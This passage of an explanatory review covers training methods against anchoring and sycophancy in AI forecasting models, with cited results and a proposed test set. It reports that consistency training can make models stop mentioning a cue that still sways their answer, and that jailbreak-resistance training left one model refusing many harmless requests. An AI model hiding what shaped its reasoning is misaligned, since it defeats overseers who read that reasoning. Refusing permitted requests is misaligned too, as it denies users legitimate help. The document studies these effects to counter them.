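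The biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. One test measured whether a model accepts a logical argument because its conclusion is believable. The OLMo and T5 base models both scored close to zero, but after their usual instruction tuning OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. A second comparison, using Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had trained, showed the same pattern across all the biases.

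The difference is modest, though. The published distances imply that bias scores were about 11% closer together for models with the same base than for models with different bases, and about 4% closer for models that shared instruction data than for those that didn't. The two bases, OLMo and T5, also differ in size and architecture, so the text they learned from may not explain the whole 11%.

These results are compatible with the large shifts that Cho and Koshiyama found. Itzhak and colleagues compared the effects of two instruction datasets, while Cho and Koshiyama compared models with and without post-training. The dataset swap suggests that ordinary changes to the instruction data won't remove a bias by accident, but it doesn't show how well targeted training would work, because neither dataset was meant to reduce bias.

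### Teaching a model to give the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training targets a bias directly. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the best-known version, which has three steps:

1. The model answers a question with no misleading cue in the prompt.
2. The researchers add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B.
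3. They train the model to respond to the altered question with the answer and reasoning it gave to the clean one.

Nobody needs to know the correct answer, which makes the method attractive for forecasting. If $x'$ is the prompt with the cue and $y$ is the model's response to the clean prompt, training minimises

$$-\log P(y \mid x')$$

The cue pointed to a randomly chosen option, so it was sometimes right. If it had always pointed to a wrong option, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested, which is also a bias.

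Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, all with a user suggesting an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. They then tested it on new questions and on eight kinds of cue it hadn't trained on. Most rows of the table show how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The row for the order of two options shows how often the model changed its choice when they swapped places. The control model had extra training on its own answers to questions without cues.

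| Cue | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Bad argument for one option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The irrelevant fact, such as that an option starts with the twelfth letter of the alphabet, is the closest thing here to an uninformative anchor. Its effect fell by more than half after training, although the model had never practised on such facts. Training did not reduce the effect of option order, perhaps because there is no piece of text to ignore. This suggests that training may not reduce framing effects either, since they also come from how a prompt presents its content rather than from an added sentence.

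Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried the method on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with a second version that trains the model's internal activations instead of its words. If $h$ stands for the activations at one layer and one position in the prompt, this version minimises the average of

$$\lVert h(\text{prompt with cue}) - h(\text{clean prompt}) \rVert^2$$

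over all layers and over the stretch of text that both prompts share at the end. The two versions were about equally good at stopping models from agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and neither noticeably harmed scores on a general knowledge test.

The side effects were clearer when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to refuse disguised harmful requests. Training on words cut the success rate of these attacks to 5.7%, but the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. With training on activations, 38.1% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much.

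### When a model stops mentioning the cue

Another side effect of consistency training on whole responses is that it discourages the model from mentioning cues. The model is trained on its response to the clean prompt, which never mentions a cue because there wasn't one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that after this training, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b were much less likely to mention a cue when it still changed their answer. Someone who reads a forecasting model's reasoning to check for anchoring would therefore see fewer signs of it even where the anchor still had an effect.

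Their alternative trains only how often the model follows the cue. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and $p_0$ the share that match it when it is absent. Each response to the prompt with the cue then earns a reward of

$$-(p - p_0)(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The reward depends only on the answer, so the model can mention the cue freely.

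This method reduced cue-following on the trained cue less than ordinary consistency training did, but its effect carried over to other cues at least as well. With gpt-oss-20b, ordinary training didn't reduce the average effect of untrained cues, because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer that the prompt attributed to the model. The new method mostly didn't reduce how often models mentioned the cue, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained one less. It needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for ordinary training, but had to generate over 16,000 responses to them.

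Imran and colleagues also outline a version for answers that aren't yes or no, which probability forecasts would require. None of these experiments used numerical anchors or forecasts, so applying them to anchoring is an extrapolation. Even if it works, consistency training can only make a forecast as good as the model's answer to the clean prompt. A model that overestimates the risk of a port closure without an anchor would learn to overestimate it with one too.

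### Rewarding forecasts by their outcomes

Training on resolved questions improves the forecast itself. Developers collect questions whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended, and have the model forecast each one several times using only information from before the outcome was known. The reward for each forecast is its Brier score with the sign reversed. Developers then adjust the model to make the highest-reward responses more likely.

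In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones, each accompanied by news headlines. The original model's Brier score was 0.215. The average of seven forecasts from the trained model scored 0.190, and the market price scored 0.151. Some of the gain may come from averaging, since an earlier version trained on only the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199.

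Similar training also improved a larger model. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions in early 2026. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, when it had prepared research in its prompt and Mantic's forecasting tools. Without them, it gained only 3 points.

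*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent system, a Qwen model trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions to search the web before forecasting. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. The questions were hard because the researchers left out those whose market price was close to 0% or 100%, yet the market price still scored 0.189. Training did improve calibration, reducing the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128.

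### Side effects of training on outcomes

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but the training method can undo this. Many developers use GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question. Its standard form divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues found that this division encouraged overconfidence. With it, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

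For example, suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 10% and 0%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it does happen, the 10% forecast scores 0.19 higher. On average, the 10% forecast scores higher by 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap the same size whether or not the event happens, so all that matters is how often each forecast scores higher, and the 0% forecast does so nine times out of ten.

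Removing the division caused other problems, including gibberish and switches between English and Chinese, which Turtel and colleagues reduced with extra penalties. They also showed the model each question only once, because repetition would let it memorise outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0 or 100% and suggests stopping early. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), raises the concern that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened. It recommends comparing this training with a separate statistical correction of the model's probabilities, using the same data and computing budget. Such a correction could fix a general lean towards "yes", but not anchoring, because it uses only the final probability and would treat a 24%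 based on evidence the same as a 24% based on an irrelevant number.

Training on outcomes can also change how a model's forecasts respond to framing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model, contradictions between paraphrased questions fell by 33%, measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them, while contradictions between a question and its negation rose by 46%. The post doesn't explain the rise. One possibility is that most yes-or-no questions in the training data ask whether something will happen, and most of those events don't happen. A model that learned to give low probabilities to any forecasting question would do so for both a question and its negation.

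The closest measurement of anchoring is by Afifi and colleagues, who calculated how much worse each model's Brier score became when they hid the market price. Their model's score worsened by about 0.04 both before and after training, so learning to research without a price didn't noticeably change how much the model gained from seeing one. But this measures how useful the price was, not how far it moved the forecasts, and it can't show what a random number would have done.

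### Changing the activations directly

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it is answering and leaves its trained weights alone. Huang and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed in their advice, one encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference, $v$. When the model answered new questions, they replaced the activations $h$ at one layer with

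$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For the group of biases that includes anchoring and neglect of base rates, this reduced the share of biased responses by 28%, averaged over Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Steering lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks by 19 points and Llama's by less than one. Steering in a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions beat it by only 1.6%. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, which could disrupt a consistent response to anchors without improving the estimates. Huang and colleagues also searched 93 combinations of layer and strength using 100 samples per group of biases, so the best result may partly reflect luck.

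A more precise intervention worked better. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on a prompt containing a user's wrong suggestion, but swapped in the activations from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model then avoided agreeing with the user 86% of the time, up from 49%. This is useful for research but not much of a remedy, because anyone who has the prompt without the suggestion can use it directly.

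### Why a proper scoring rule won't remove every anchor

The Brier score rewards a model for reporting the probability $q$ of an event given everything in the prompt, including any anchor. The effect of training on outcomes should therefore depend on how anchors were related to outcomes in the training data.

Suppose first that the training prompts contain random numbers. They say nothing about the outcome, so $q$ is the same with or without them. A model that moves a fraction $w$ of the way from its own estimate $m$ to the anchor $a$ loses an average of

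$$w^2(a-m)^2$$

The loss is zero only when $w$ is zero, so training should gradually remove the anchoring. If the prompts contain market prices instead, $q$ depends on the number in the prompt, and a model with $w = 0$ scores worse. Training then moves $w$ towards the value that worked best on those prices.

Most real training sets contain few deliberately random numbers, so the reward provides little information about how to treat them. The model's behaviour then depends on how it generalises from the other numbers in its training data. If nearly every percentage in its training prompts was relevant, it may well learn to take percentages near a question into account.

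Even with random anchors in the data, outcomes provide only a weak training signal. In the port example, an irrelevant 60% moved the forecast from a correct 15% to 24%. That worsens the expected score by 0.0081, but the score on any one question depends far more on whether the event happens. It would take about 250 such questions to detect the harm at two standard errors. Consistency training avoids this problem because it compares two answers and doesn't need the outcome.

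Now suppose a model trains with useful prices. As in the earlier example of a forecaster working alone, the prices have a typical error of 10 percentage points and the model's own research has a typical error of 20. The best weight on the price is therefore 0.8, and training pushes the model towards that weight.

A shipping company then uses the model to decide whether to buy backup capacity, which is worthwhile if the risk of a long port closure is above 12%. The model finds a fresh report that hackers have entered the port's systems. Based on the report alone, it would put the risk at 30%, but the prompt also contains a market price of 5% from before the report. The model gives the price a weight of 0.8, because that earned the best reward in training. It therefore answers 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%, and the company doesn't buy the backup.

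Adding old prices to the training data helps only if the model can distinguish them from current ones. Suppose half the prices are old, with a typical error of 40 points. If the prompts include dates, the model can learn a weight of 0.8 for current prices and 0.2 for old ones, and would answer 25% in the port case. Without dates, it has to use one weight for both. The best is 0.32, which is too low for current prices and too high for old ones.

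Chandak and colleagues ran into a version of this problem by accident. Over 40% of the questions selected for their dataset initially contained the answer in the text. When they trained a model without removing these leaks, it became worse at forecasting. They suggest that it learned shortcuts. A leaked answer is a very informative anchor, so training rewards the model for copying it, but copying doesn't help with questions that don't contain the answer.

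### Training a model to ignore too much

Training can also overcorrect, which can harm forecasts more than the original bias. If a developer trained a model to give the same forecast with and without any added number, including market prices, the model would pass every test with random anchors but ignore some of the best evidence available. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price worsened the Brier scores of leading models by 0.055 to 0.075, about seven to nine times the loss from the irrelevant 60% in the port example.

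Consistency training is therefore safe only for context that should never affect the answer, and someone has to decide which context that is. A slot machine's number clearly qualifies, but a friend's reassurance about a patient's symptoms deserves a little weight. A model trained to ignore all bystanders might also disregard a nurse who has examined the patient.

### A test that would catch both failures

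A test set has to include both anchors that should move the forecast and anchors that shouldn't. The table lists anchors that could be added to the port question, with the same number used in as many rows as possible. It builds on the earlier idea of relabelling market prices.

| Added to the prompt | Correct response | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A number labelled as random | No change | Anchoring |
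| An irrelevant percentage in a news summary | No change | Reliance on labels to spot irrelevant numbers |
| A current market price | A shift that past accuracy justifies | Ignoring evidence, or copying it |
| A price from before important news | A smaller shift | Treating all prices alike |
| Five articles quoting the current price already given | No further shift | Counting the same evidence repeatedly |

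A model has to pass both the current-price and random-number parts of the test to show that it has learned to tell the two apart. Suppose the right weight for current prices is 0.8. A model that gives every number that weight would look excellent on a test containing only current prices, even though random numbers would sway it just as much. If the test contained only random numbers, a model that ignores every number would look perfect.

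The developer should run the test before and after training, and also on a control model given the same amount of ordinary training, as Chua and colleagues did. Some kinds of anchor should appear only in the test. If the training used slot machines, for example, the test could use dice, invoice numbers or a strike that closed 60% of another country's terminals. The developer should also record how often the model mentions an anchor that changed its answer, because if mentions fall but the anchoring index doesn't, training has only hidden the problem.

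The rows in which the forecast should stay the same don't require outcomes, so a developer can use them on questions about catastrophic risks that may never resolve.
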